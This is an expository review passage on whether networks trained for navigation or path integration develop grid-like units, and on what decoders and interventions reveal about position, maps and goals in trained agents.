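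## Do networks trained to navigate develop grid-like codes?

A decoder can show that a hidden state contains an agent's position, but not how individual units encode it. Grid cells encode position in an unusually regular format, and researchers have trained thousands of networks to find out when the same format appears. This matters for goals because an animal could find the direct route to a remembered goal by comparing the grid code for its current position with the one for the goal, an idea called vector-based navigation. Artificial networks sometimes develop grid-like units, but in the best-known experiments these came from training a network to report its position, not from rewarding an agent for reaching goals.

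### The grid score

A perfect hexagonal lattice looks the same after a rotation of 60° around any of its points. The grid score, or gridness, measures how close a unit's spatial activity pattern comes to this symmetry. To compute it, researchers first divide the arena into small squares and average the unit's activity over all visits to each square. They then correlate this map with copies of itself shifted by every distance and direction. Plotting the correlations gives a second map, the autocorrelogram, in which a hexagonal lattice produces a central peak surrounded by six others.

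The next step is to cut out a ring that contains the six outer peaks but not the central one, and to correlate it with rotated copies of itself. Rotations of 60° and 120° move peaks onto peaks, while rotations of 30°, 90° and 150° move peaks onto gaps. If r(θ) is the correlation after a rotation by θ, the score is

g = min[r(60°), r(120°)] − max[r(30°), r(90°), r(150°)].

If the correlation is 0.7 at 60° and 120°, −0.3 at 30° and 150°, and −0.2 at 90°, the score is 0.7 − (−0.2) = 0.9. A square lattice looks the same after a 90° rotation, so its correlation at 90° is close to 1 and its score is well below zero.

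The score needs a threshold, because irregular maps can look slightly hexagonal by chance. Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, cut each unit's map into its firing fields, scattered the fields at random 100 times, and took the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as the threshold. The threshold was 0.37 on average. About one scattered map in 20 exceeds this kind of threshold, so a layer of 512 units would contain about 26 "grid-like" units by chance.

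A high score doesn't guarantee a lattice either. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete examined many networks and found units that scored highly because their maps had triangular symmetry, even though no pattern repeated across the arena. They therefore treat the number of units above the threshold as an upper limit on the number of grid cells.

### Cueva and Wei's path integrator

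In *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a plain recurrent network of 100 units on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. At each of 500 time steps, the network received the speed and direction of a simulated animal, and two outputs, each a weighted sum of the unit activities, had to match the animal's x and y coordinates. Training minimised the squared error in these coordinates, plus penalties for large input and output weights and for high activity. The activity penalty represented the energy neurons use to fire. The network received no reward.

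After training, some units fired on a regular lattice. Others fired in parallel bands or along one wall, and most of the rest had stable but irregular firing maps. The units that fired along walls appeared early in training and the grid-like ones later, roughly the order in which border cells and grid cells mature in young rats.

The lattices were rectangular in a square arena and closer to triangular in triangular and hexagonal arenas, whereas rats usually have triangular lattices even in square rooms. Cueva and Wei note that laboratory rats have probably experienced rooms of other shapes, and suggest raising rats in a single square environment to see whether their grid cells develop square lattices too. The network's lattices also repeated only a few times across the arena. The experiment shows that periodic tuning can appear without any periodic input, but a square lattice would not count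 as grid-like under the hexagonal grid score.

### Banino's grid network and the agent built on it

Banino and colleagues used a larger network and a different target. An LSTM with 128 units received the forward speed and turning speed of a simulated rat in a square arena 2.2 m wide. The LSTM fed a layer of 512 linear units, which fed two sets of outputs. At every step, one set had to match the activity of 256 simulated place cells, and the other had to match that of 12 simulated head-direction cells, each most active when the animal faces a particular direction. The training algorithm silenced a random half of the linear units at each step, a technique called dropout that prevents a network from relying too heavily on any one unit.

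The network learned to path integrate, with an average error of 16 cm after 15 seconds, compared with 91 cm for an untrained network. Of the 512 linear units, 129 (25.2 per cent) exceeded the grid-score threshold, about five times as many as expected by chance. Their spacings clustered around 47, 70 and 106 cm, each about 1.5 times the one before, as in rats. When Banino and colleagues retrained the network 100 times from different starting weights, an average of 23 per cent of the units were grid-like. No grid-like units appeared when the network was trained without dropout.

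All these units were in the linear layer, which reads from the LSTM's memory but keeps no information between time steps itself. Grid-like tuning in this layer is therefore evidence about how the network transforms its memory to produce outputs, and only indirect evidence about the LSTM's hidden state.

The navigating agent combined this grid network with a vision network and a second LSTM, the policy LSTM. The vision network learned to predict place-cell and head-direction activity from the agent's view. It passed its predictions to the grid network on about 5 per cent of steps so that the grid network could correct its errors. The policy LSTM chose the actions. Its inputs were visual features from a separate image network, the last reward, the last action, the current activity of the linear layer (the "current grid code") and that layer's activity when the agent last reached the goal (the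 "goal grid code"). The goal grid code was zero until the agent had found the goal in that episode.

Only the policy LSTM and its image network learned from reward. The grid and vision networks continued to learn from the correct place-cell and head-direction activities, and no error signals passed between them and the policy. Reward could influence the grid network only through the agent's behaviour, which determined which paths entered the training data. Supervised training on position had produced the grid-like units, which made up 21.4 per cent of the agent's linear layer.

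The position targets were an auxiliary objective, a training target added to the reward objective, even though they trained a separate part of the agent. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also gave their foraging agents a position objective, so reward alone cannot explain those agents' spatial codes either.

### The dispute over training targets

The simulated place cells mattered a great deal. In *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) proposed a mathematical explanation for the lattices. They replaced the single bump of each simulated place cell with a centre-surround shape, a narrow positive bump minus a broader one, which makes the cell's target activity negative in a ring around its preferred spot.

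The theory asks which activity patterns g, one for each unit, best reconstruct the targets P. It minimises

‖P − g gᵀP‖² + a penalty on g, subject to gᵀg = I.

The solution depends on P only through PPᵀ, which records how similar the targets are at each pair of places. If this similarity depends only on the separation between the places, the best patterns consist of waves across the arena, and the wavelengths with the most power in the targets dominate. For a difference of two Gaussians with equal volume and widths σ_E (centre) and σ_I (surround), the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k is proportional to

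exp(−σ_E²k²/2) − exp(−σ_I²k²/2).

This is zero at k = 0, rises to a peak and falls again. The peak lies at k² = 4 ln(σ_I/σ_E) / (σ_I² − σ_E²). If σ_E is 12 cm and σ_I is 24 cm, the strongest wavelength is about 78 cm. A single Gaussian is strongest at k = 0, which corresponds to uniform activity.

Waves of the same wavelength can form stripes, squares or hexagons. In the theory, requiring activity to be non-negative favours three waves at 60° to one another, which sum to a hexagonal lattice.

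Schaeffer and colleagues then tested how often grids appear. They trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, activation function, optimiser, training targets and other settings. They counted a network as able to path integrate if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit had a grid score above 0.8. Most networks learned to path integrate, but few had even one unit above that grid score.

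Whether grids appeared depended mostly on the training target. Networks trained to output x and y coordinates, polar coordinates or single Gaussian bumps did not develop hexagonal grids. Grids appeared mainly with a target called the difference of softmaxes, in which each of the two bumps is divided by its total over all the simulated cells, so the centre and the surround largely cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues found this target in the code behind several earlier papers, which had described an ordinary difference of Gaussians with equal heights. The equal-height version produced no grids, and the formula above helps to explain why. The broader bump has more volume, so uniform activity is again the strongest component.

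Modest changes in the width of the centre could also make the grids disappear. The width determined the spacing of the lattice, and each network developed only one spacing, whereas a rat's grid cells have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as real place cells often have, the networks still tracked position accurately but developed no grid cells.

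Grids were rare in this sweep, but their frequency depends on which settings the researchers chose to vary, so it is not the probability that a navigating network will have them. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, which should have made grids more common. The finding about targets doesn't depend on this frequency. Networks with equally accurate position estimates could have grids or lack them, so accurate path integration does not require grid-like units.

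Sorscher and colleagues replied the same month the critique appeared at a conference. *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) argues that "hexagonal grid cells robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". On this view, the many networks without grids confirm the theory, since most of them had targets that should not produce grids. The highlights of their longer statement of the theory, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023), state that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells. The highlights omit the centre-surround targets, although the short summary printed with them mentions a centre-surround condition.

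Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, object that the theory is about the targets, not path integration. A shallow network trained only to reconstruct the same targets also develops grids, even though it receives no velocity input and does no path integration. When they tested the theory's predictions further, most networks had no grids, even within the narrow range of difference-of-Gaussians targets that should produce them. One run that produced grids failed to do so when repeated with two other random seeds. The nonnegativity requirement increased the scores for square lattices as well as hexagonal ones.

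The two groups also disagreed about targets made of single Gaussian bumps, which Banino and colleagues had used. Sorscher and colleagues released code in which such targets did produce lattices, though square ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found that these lattices disappeared when they reduced the dropout, lowered the learning rate or changed the optimiser, while path integration remained accurate. The recurrent units in this model had no lattices; the patterns appeared in the layer after the LSTM, as in Banino's network.

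Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. The theory needs individual place cells to have an inhibitory surround and the population to cover space evenly, but real place cells tend to cluster around borders, landmarks and reward locations.

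Both sides accept that centre-surround targets can produce hexagonal units and that networks can path integrate without such units. They disagree about how reliably the theory predicts the results and whether it is fair to attribute the grids to path integration. This suggests that a researcher who finds grid-like units in an agent's memory should look first at the training targets for the cause.

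### Path integration, decodability and biological limits

*If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews this literature. They argue that it has largely converged, and that grid cells are the best code for position when three requirements apply together: the network must be able to path integrate, a nonlinear decoder must tell places apart accurately, and the code must stay within biological limits such as low, nonnegative firing rates.

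Grid cells come in modules, and the cells in a module share one lattice, shifted by different amounts. The argument starts from this shared lattice, which the grid score does not measure. If a cell is active and the animal takes a step north, the next active cell is the one whose lattice lies one step further north. This rule works in every firing field, so the network needs to learn it only once. Cells with irregularly scattered fields would need a separate rule for each combination of active cells.

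Dorrell and Whittington express the requirement as

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x),

where g(x) is the population activity at place x and W(Δx) is a matrix that depends on the movement but not on the place. Models without this requirement can produce hexagonal maps, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated by 30° relative to each other. Adding path integration aligns them.

The second requirement explains why an animal has several modules. A linear measure of quality rewards the network for further separating the codes of places that are already easy to distinguish. A nonlinear measure instead adds a penalty proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²) for each pair of places that should differ, where d is the distance between their activity patterns. Increasing d from σ to 2σ reduces the exponential from 0.61 to 0.14, but increasing it from 3σ to 4σ reduces it by only about 0.01. The penalty therefore falls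 most when the network separates places whose codes are still similar, which favours combining modules with different spacings.

With few neurons, the optimal codes in their simulations were as follows.

| Measure of quality | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |

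Place cells were best in all four cases when there were more neurons than places to distinguish. Artificial agents often have hundreds of hidden units and navigate small mazes, so training may not favor a grid code even in an agent that path integrates perfectly.

Dorrell and Whittington also address the earlier dispute in their review. They consider the need for precise parameters interesting but not fatal, because the brain could have those parameters. They consider the centre-surround place cells a more serious problem, because ordinary Gaussian fields fit recordings better.

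Their synthesis also has limits. They know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution, and both use the nonlinear objective that Dorrell and his colleagues proposed. Both also give the network a different weight matrix for each movement, whereas an ordinary recurrent agent receives its movement as one of its inputs. No model yet reproduces all the main features of the grid system, which include cells that combine a lattice with a preferred heading. The theory describes which codes are optimal under certain requirements, and training by reward may impose different requirements.

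### Grid and place fields from predicting observations

In *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network of 2,048 units without position targets. The network received a noisy, partly masked sensory observation and the animal's speed and rotation, and had to predict the next complete observation. Half of the units received these inputs directly, and the rest received signals only from within the network. Each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory throughout training, a constraint known as Dale's law.

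One trained network had 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like units, with a grid-score threshold of 0.3. Most of the grid-like units received no direct input. When Wang and colleagues removed Dale's law, only 3 grid-like units remained. No grid-like units appeared when they let the network learn a constant offset for each unit, which could suppress activity without inhibition. Both grid-like and place-like units still appeared without the movement input, perhaps because the network could infer movement from changes in what it observed.

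Place-like units emerged more consistently than grid-like units. Ten networks with different random seeds had an average of 299 place-like units, with a standard deviation of 5, and 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19. Lowering the threshold for grid-like units to 0.1 raised their count in the first network from 58 to 542, about a quarter of all units. Wang and colleagues used this lower threshold when they varied noise, masking and decay across 1,000 training configurations. Place-like units appeared in nearly all of these, while grid-like periodicity depended on the amount of noise and did not appear when masking was heavy.

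This model shows that a network can develop grid-like units without being given coordinates or simulated place cells. Position still shaped the training targets, because the simulated observations changed smoothly across the arena. The network had no goal and received no reward, and it developed only one module.

### Removing grid-like units

Tuning alone does not show that a network uses the tuned units. Banino and colleagues tested whether the agent uses them by silencing units in the goal grid code, the copy of the linear layer's activity that gives the policy LSTM the goal's location. They first trained an agent with random gaps in this input so that it would not fail completely when some units were missing. They then silenced the most grid-like quarter of the units and compared the effect with that of two other lesions of the same size.

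The agent scored 126.1 points per episode with its grid-like units silenced, compared with 152.5 after silencing randomly chosen units and 151.7 after silencing units with several irregular firing fields. Each arrival at the goal earns 10 points, so the agent made about 2.6 fewer visits per episode without its grid-like units. The correlation between the decoded and true distance to the goal was also lower, at 0.38 compared with 0.45 after silencing random units.

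The irregular units are a good control because they have roughly as many fields as the grid-like units. The effect was modest, though, and some of the damage may have come from losing information about direction. Banino and colleagues excluded strongly direction-tuned units from the random lesion, and the irregular units they silenced were not strongly direction-tuned either. But they chose the grid-like units by grid score alone, and in the earlier supervised network about 11 per cent of grid-like units also had significant direction tuning.

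Schøyen and colleagues (2023), by contrast, attribute path integration in virtual agents to cells other than grid cells. According to Dorrell and Whittington, they found that a standard recurrent path integrator can still track position without its grid cells, and that cells with band-like maps seem to do most of the path integration. Chu and colleagues later offered an explanation. The network splits two-dimensional movement into movements along separate directions, and a ring of band-like cells keeps track of each. The network then combines the bands into grids because the centre-surround targets favour hexagonal patterns.

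The two results are compatible because the lesions tested different functions. Schøyen and colleagues tested which cells update the network's estimate of its position. Banino and colleagues left that process intact and damaged the goal information that a second network received. Grid-like units could be unnecessary for computing a position and still be useful to a policy that has learned to use them.

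The brain may differ from these networks in this respect. Dorrell and Whittington describe an experiment by Gil and colleagues, who removed a type of glutamate receptor from brain regions next to the hippocampus of mice. This disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. So similar tuning in a rat and a network doesn't show that the units have the same role.

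### Agents trained by reward alone

None of the grid-like units described so far emerged from training on reward. The networks of Cueva and Wei and of Banino and colleagues developed them when trained on position targets, and the network of Wang and colleagues did so when trained to predict observations. An agent trained only to collect reward might instead develop place-like fields, direction tuning or neither.

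Such agents can encode position, as the T-maze agents of Lambrechts and colleagues did without being given position as a training target. But the mutual information measured in those agents does not depend on how position is encoded, so a single unit whose activity rises along the corridor could carry the same information as a row of place cells.

Banino and colleagues trained a comparison agent from reward alone, with images but no grid network. They decoded the straight-line distance and the direction to the goal from each agent's hidden state in their multi-room maze. The correlations with the true values were lower in the reward-only agent than in the grid agent, by 0.57 for distance and 0.66 for direction. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, the reward-only agent's correlations were at most 0.43 and 0.34. It also scored 137 points, against 346.5 for the grid agent, so its code for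 the goal may be weak because it had not learned the task well. The decoder used the whole population of units, so these results do not show whether any single unit had a place field or a preferred direction.

Networks trained to navigate may develop place-like fields more often than grids. Place-like units emerged more robustly in Wang and colleagues' model, and place cells are the optimal code in Dorrell and Whittington's analysis when neurons are plentiful. A reward-trained agent also needs only to distinguish places that require different actions or predict different rewards, rather than know its position equally well everywhere. Its units may therefore respond to junctions and goals but respond similarly in other places.

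A place-like field in such an agent would not be enough to show a memory for place. A unit that responds to a view visible only from one corner will have a field there even if the network has no memory. Distant landmarks can also produce direction tuning without memory. Places that look identical, like the cells of a T-maze corridor, allow a better test.

An agent's habits can also produce false fields. Suppose an agent always crosses the eastern half of an arena heading north and the western half heading south. A unit that responds only when the agent heads north will be active throughout the eastern half and nowhere else, so its map will appear to show a large place field. The same problem occurs with rats on a narrow track, but a trained agent can be even more repetitive. Researchers can avoid this problem by forcing the agent to visit each place from several directions and computing a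 separate map for each heading.

### What a grid-like code reveals about a goal

A grid-like code for an agent's current position does not reveal where the agent is going. Two agents at the same point in a corridor could have identical grid codes while one heads for the north arm and the other for the south arm. To reveal a goal, the agent's memory must also encode the goal's location, or the distance and direction to it.

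Vector-based navigation finds the route between two places from their position codes. Suppose a track has six places, numbered 0 to 5, and two modules that repeat every three and every four places. Place 1 has the code (1, 1), because it is one step into the cycle of each module. Place 5 has the code (2, 1). Subtracting the first code from the second gives (1, 0). This means the route from place 1 to place 5 is four steps forward, because four is the only displacement possible on this track that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by three and 0 when divided by four. The same subtraction works for any pair of places on the track, including pairs the agent has never travelled between. In two dimensions, the result is a distance and a direction.

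The policy LSTM in Banino and colleagues' agent received both of the codes needed for this as inputs. To test whether the policy used the goal code, they let an agent reach the goal six times in an open arena, then replaced the goal grid code with the activity recorded at another point the agent had visited. The agent went straight to that point and circled it, although there was nothing there. An agent trained without the goal grid code performed only as well as the reward-only agent.

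The replacement test is strong evidence that the agent's behaviour depended on the goal code. However, the agent's designers had the code stored outside the recurrent network and supplied again at every step. The test therefore changed an input, unlike interventions on codes for plans or behaviours inside a hidden state, and it does not show that a recurrent network had learned to remember a goal. Replacing a different code, even one without grid-like units, could have had the same effect if the policy had learned to use that code.

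Decoding gives some evidence that the policy LSTM turned the two codes into a vector. Banino and colleagues used ridge regression to read the distance and direction to the goal from the LSTM's hidden state, shortly after the agent had found the goal and been moved to a new starting point. In the open arena, the decoded values correlated more strongly with the true values than those from an agent that received place-cell activity instead, by 0.17 for distance and 0.22 for direction. The agent also tended to move less accurately towards the goal in episodes with larger decoding errors, but this correlation was weak, with a magnitude of about 0.22.

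This analysis is less conclusive for two reasons. First, the decoder was trained on later steps of the same episodes it was tested on, and the goal stayed in one place throughout each episode, so the decoder could have learned something about individual episodes as well as a general code for distance and direction. Second, the policy LSTM received both grid codes as inputs. Fitting a nonlinear decoder to those inputs would show how much of the vector was available before the LSTM processed them.

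In a maze with five parallel corridors, only one corridor was open until the agent first reached the goal, and then all five were open. The grid agent usually took the new, more direct route, as vector-based navigation should allow. It scored 124.1 points, compared with 60.9 for the agent with place-cell inputs and 59.7 for the reward-only agent. But the grid agent's linear layer also contained direction-tuned, border-like and irregular units, so the comparison does not show that the grid-like units caused the higher score.

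Even a clear vector code would only show where the agent's goal is, not what the agent wants there. If a red key and a blue door are side by side, an agent seeking the key and an agent seeking the door will have almost the same vector. To tell these goals apart, researchers would have to move the objects apart and see which one the vector points to. They could also distinguish the vector from the next action by putting a wall across the direct route, so that the agent must first walk west to reach a goal in the east.

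## What decoders have read from trained agents

Banino and colleagues' agent received its goal code as an input, so it did not have to remember its goal. Other researchers have fitted decoders to the hidden states of agents that forage, cross unfamiliar houses or walk like flies. Most of these decoders recover where an agent is, where it has been or what has just happened to it. There is less evidence about goals, and in several studies the decoded variable was closely related to something the network received as input or learned to output.

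### Position in a foraging agent

Simmons-Edler and colleagues built ForageWorld, a survival game on a 96 × 96 grid with a new layout in every episode. The agent starts in the centre and sees only the 9 × 11 squares around it, about 1 per cent of the arena. It must find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and avoid predators. Cows become scarce where the agent has been eating, so it must move on and come back later. It earns 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 points less for each one that is below half.

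The agent's memory was a GRU with 512 units, trained for 3 billion steps. The agent received its food, water and energy levels as input at every step, but it had to remember where it had found food. Trained agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to known patches by direct routes, while agents without recurrence got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

The network had to output its position relative to its starting point as well as collect reward. This matters for interpreting the results, because the decoders were trained to predict almost the same variable. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a separate ridge regression for each time offset and could decode the agent's position relative to the origin better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. Accuracy improved over training and was somewhat higher in networks with 90 per cent of their weights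 pruned. A single decoder also worked across many arenas, probably because the grid always had the same size and orientation. Decoders for egocentric position stayed at chance.

When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position objective, decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance. They conclude that the reward objective alone did not lead the network to encode position. This conclusion may be too strong, since a ridge decoder would miss a nonlinear code, or one for position relative to the last patch instead of the starting point. But the position code they found clearly came from the training target, as did the grid-like units in earlier networks.

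Agents without the position objective did worse in large arenas but about as well in small ones, and their movement patterns changed little. Much of the foraging behaviour therefore does not seem to need a position code that a linear decoder can read.

### Does decoding the future show planning?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues take the decoding of future positions as support for long-horizon planning. But present position and heading could be enough to explain these scores. The agent's position k steps from now is

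p(t + k) = p(t) + d(t, k),

where d is the displacement over those k steps. The auxiliary objective trained the network to report p(t), so a decoder gets the first term almost for free.

The first term can account for most of the score. If an agent's positions were spread evenly over the arena, each coordinate would have a standard deviation of about 28 squares. Suppose the agent typically moves 10 squares along each axis over 50 steps. Its current position alone would then explain about 87 per cent of the variance in its future position. The figure of 10 squares is only an illustration, but these agents did spend about a quarter of their time asleep, when they could not move.

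The ridge regression solution is linear in the targets. With the same data and penalty, the decoder for future position is therefore the sum of a decoder for current position and a decoder for displacement, so any evidence of a plan has to come from the displacement decoder.

The chance-level egocentric result may undermine the planning interpretation, depending on how the egocentric target was defined. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the target in one place as relative to the agent and in another as relative to its body orientation. If the target was the displacement from the agent's current square, the decoders found no linear information about where the agent would go next, and the future-position scores came entirely from current position. If the target also rotated with the agent's body, a linear decoder could fail even though the network encoded displacement in world coordinates,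 and whether the agent plans would remain an open question.

In the same study, the decoders for past and future positions relied on overlapping sets of units, but the overlap shrank at longer offsets. This could mean that separate groups of units handled memory and prediction, which would favour planning, but the agent's heading could produce the same pattern. If the agent is at position p(t) and moves at a steady velocity v(t), its position k steps later is roughly p(t) + k v(t), and its position k steps earlier was roughly p(t) − k v(t). The velocity term has opposite signs in the two decoders and grows with k, so their weights should diverge at longer offsets even if the agent has no plan.

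The agents' choices between food patches would test planning better than a comparison with the average displacement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues analysed 7,978 decisions to revisit a patch, dating each decision to 50 steps before the agent ate there. Agents preferred patches that they had visited recently and where they had seen more cows, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met more predators. This analysis used each patch's history but not the hidden state. If a decoder could predict the chosen patch from the hidden state better than a model given the agent's position, heading and patch histories, that would be good evidence of a remembered destination.

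Decoding future positions cannot show that the agents plan, though they may well do so. Agents that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, provide better evidence because researchers have both decoded their plans and intervened on them.

### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. They rewarded the agents for getting closer to the point and for stopping within 0.2 m of it, and used no position objective. The agents were "blind" in that they had no camera, touch sensor or other way to detect walls.

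At every step, a three-layer LSTM received the coordinates of the goal, the agent's position and heading relative to its starting point, its last action, and a signal that showed when the goal was less than half a metre away. The agent therefore only had to remember where it had found obstacles, not its goal or position.

The agents reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses they had never visited, while agents without memory almost never did. Wijmans and colleagues measured efficiency by dividing the length of the shortest path by the length of the agent's path, counting failures as zero. The agents averaged 62.9 per cent. A simple "bug" algorithm, which heads straight for the goal and follows any wall it hits, averaged only 46 per cent, even with an oracle choosing the better way to turn at each wall.

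They also tested how much history the agents used by rebuilding the LSTM's state from only the last k observations. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent walks about 89 m. The worse performance at smaller k may come partly from giving the network states it never met in training. Agents trained with a fixed memory length also did better with longer memories, but even those trained with 256 steps, the longest feasible length, did not match the unrestricted agents. These behavioural results suggest that the agents use a long memory, but they don't show what the agents remember.

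#### Collisions and maps

The agents had no collision sensor, but a linear classifier applied to the LSTM's state could detect with 98 per cent accuracy whether the last action had ended in a collision. Ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96 per cent accuracy. Wijmans and colleagues compare these scores with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Always guessing the more common outcome would be a stricter baseline, since it could score well above 50 per cent if collisions were rare.

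A collision is also easy to infer, since the network needs to remember only one earlier position. If the last action was "forward" and the agent has hardly moved, it has hit something. Still, collision was neither an input nor a training target, and it was obviously useful to the agents, which spent most of their time following walls.

Wijmans and colleagues looked for maps in the agents' memory by training a separate convolutional network to predict a floor plan from the LSTM's final state. The plan showed which places within 2.5 m of the agent's path were free to walk on. They scored each plan by intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The average was 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for an untrained LSTM given the observations from the same paths, so recurrence alone cannot explain the result.

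The floor plans also depended on what the decoder had learned about houses. If an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's memory was necessary for these maps but not sufficient. Another useful baseline would be a decoder that received only the list of places the agent had visited, since that list is already a partial map of where an agent can walk.

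The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. The untrained network's maps scored higher on intersection over union (42.9 per cent, against 40.1 for the trained agent), but the trained agent's maps scored higher on a measure that weights free and blocked space equally (61.8 against 53.1 per cent). Wijmans and colleagues suspect that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution, which would make sense because an agent that can see a wall has less need to remember it.

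#### Past, future and detours

Wijmans and colleagues also decoded past and future locations, expressed as displacements from the agent's current position. For locations 100 steps in the past, the average error was 1.0 m, compared with 3.2 m for baseline decoders that received a hidden state from a different episode. The decoder also had a lower error than this baseline for locations 10 steps in the future. Further into the future, its absolute error was no lower than the baseline's, and its error relative to the distance travelled was higher.

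Decoders could read little about the distant future from the blind agents' hidden states once the target no longer included current position, as one would expect if the long horizon in ForageWorld came mainly from current position. The comparison is imperfect, because a blind agent in a strange house can foresee less than an agent returning to a familiar patch. Wijmans and colleagues note that the largest errors came when agents had to backtrack, and an agent that knew it would have to turn back would not have gone that way.

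Wijmans and colleagues also argue that the maps depend on the agent's goal. Agents often made excursions, which are detours that loop back towards where they began. Of 216 episodes that the researchers labelled by hand, 62 per cent contained at least one excursion, and the average excursion lasted about 100 steps. The decoder recovered places visited on an excursion less accurately than places on the rest of the agent's path. The researchers conclude that the agents forget detours that are irrelevant to reaching the goal.

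The evidence for this conclusion is indirect, because an excursion has a different shape from a purposeful route and might be harder to reconstruct regardless of the goal. A more direct test would lead agents along the same path with different goals in their input, then compare what a decoder could recover.

### Transplanting a memory

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether one agent could use another's memory. After the first agent had walked from a start to a target, they copied its final LSTM state into a second agent with the same start and target. The second agent had the same architecture and sensors, but they trained it separately to begin each episode with such a memory.

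The second agent's efficiency was 85.0 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the first. It rarely followed walls and left out most of the first agent's excursions. The memory was equally useful for walking from the target back to the start, so it contained more than a list of actions to repeat.

The 22-point difference overstates the effect of the memory. A better estimate is about 13 points, the transplant's lead over two control conditions in which the second agent began with either an empty memory or the state of an untrained LSTM that had followed the first agent's path. The second agents in these controls scored about 72 per cent, already well above the first agent, partly because Wijmans and colleagues left out the episodes in which the first agent had failed. Without those episodes, which scored zero, the first agent's average would be about 66 per cent.

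The second agent also took shortcuts through places that the first had not visited. In episodes where the first agent's path was inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 m from the nearest point on the first agent's path, and 0.55 m on the return journey. Wijmans and colleagues infer that the memory includes guesses about unexplored space. But the memory might contain only the places visited, and the second agent might have learned that the space between two nearby free points is usually free too.

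This experiment shows more than a decoded floor plan does, because the transplanted information improved navigation. But the second agent had learned to interpret the memory, much as a decoder does, so its success does not establish how the first agent used that information. The transplant gave the second agent knowledge of the house but not a goal, since that agent received the target's coordinates in its own input at every step.

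### Subgoals in a sequence model

Showing that a network has inferred a goal requires a task in which the input never states the goal. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, but their network was a transformer that imitated expert agents. A transformer can consult the whole history of observations again at every step and has no hidden state like the one a recurrent agent carries forward.

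The experts moved around a 7 × 7 grid with eight coloured squares and had to visit certain colours in order. Each subgoal was one of four pairs of colours, such as colour 0 then colour 1. Each training task was a sequence of three subgoals, in which the first and last could be the same. The transformer learned to predict the experts' next actions from what they had observed, without being told the task. Kobayashi and colleagues then trained linear probes to identify the current subgoal from the activity at each layer. Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent in the early layers to about 50 per cent around the middle of the network, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

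The network clearly represented something about the subgoal, but 50 per cent accuracy is easy to reach on the training tasks. Once an expert has visited the first colour of a pair, the subgoal is certain. Once it has completed a pair, only two of the four subgoals can come next, because the 16 training tasks include only some of the possible orders. If every leg of the journey took equally long, an observer who knew these tasks and kept track of the visited colours would identify the subgoal correctly about 71 per cent of the time, without considering which way the expert was heading.

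A partial record of visited colours could therefore produce a score of 50 per cent, so the score does not show that the network inferred the expert's destination from its movements. Scoring the probes only on the steps before the expert reached the first colour of a pair would be more informative, especially with a baseline given the colours the expert had already visited.

Kobayashi and colleagues also changed the network's activity. For each subgoal they learned a matrix U, and they replaced the activity e at one layer with e + Ue. Switching between these matrices in the right order could make the model complete longer sequences of subgoals in orders it had never encountered in training. This worked best near the middle of the network, although probes could read the subgoal from there through the final layer, so the layers where a variable is decodable are not always the best places to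 change behaviour.

This intervention still does not show that the model's own subgoal code drives its actions. Kobayashi and colleagues trained each matrix to produce the right behaviour, so a matrix could have steered the model without using that code. The method also worked on a state-space model that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. That model does have a recurrent state, but the matrices acted on the activity passing between its layers, not on that state.

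### Predicting the turns of a simulated fly

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, tried to predict an agent's voluntary actions several seconds in advance. Their agents controlled a simulated fruit fly, choosing every tenth of a second whether to walk forward, turn, stop or groom. The agents received no external reward and trained instead under 20 intrinsic objectives, such as seeking novelty. Kutscher and colleagues compared the agents with recordings from real flies that walked on a ball in the dark.

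The agent that best matched the flies used an objective called DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"). At the start of each episode, it received one of 50 skill labels at random. It earned reward when a classifier could identify the label from the agent's sensory features, so it learned a distinct way of moving for each label. The label was part of the LSTM's input at every step.

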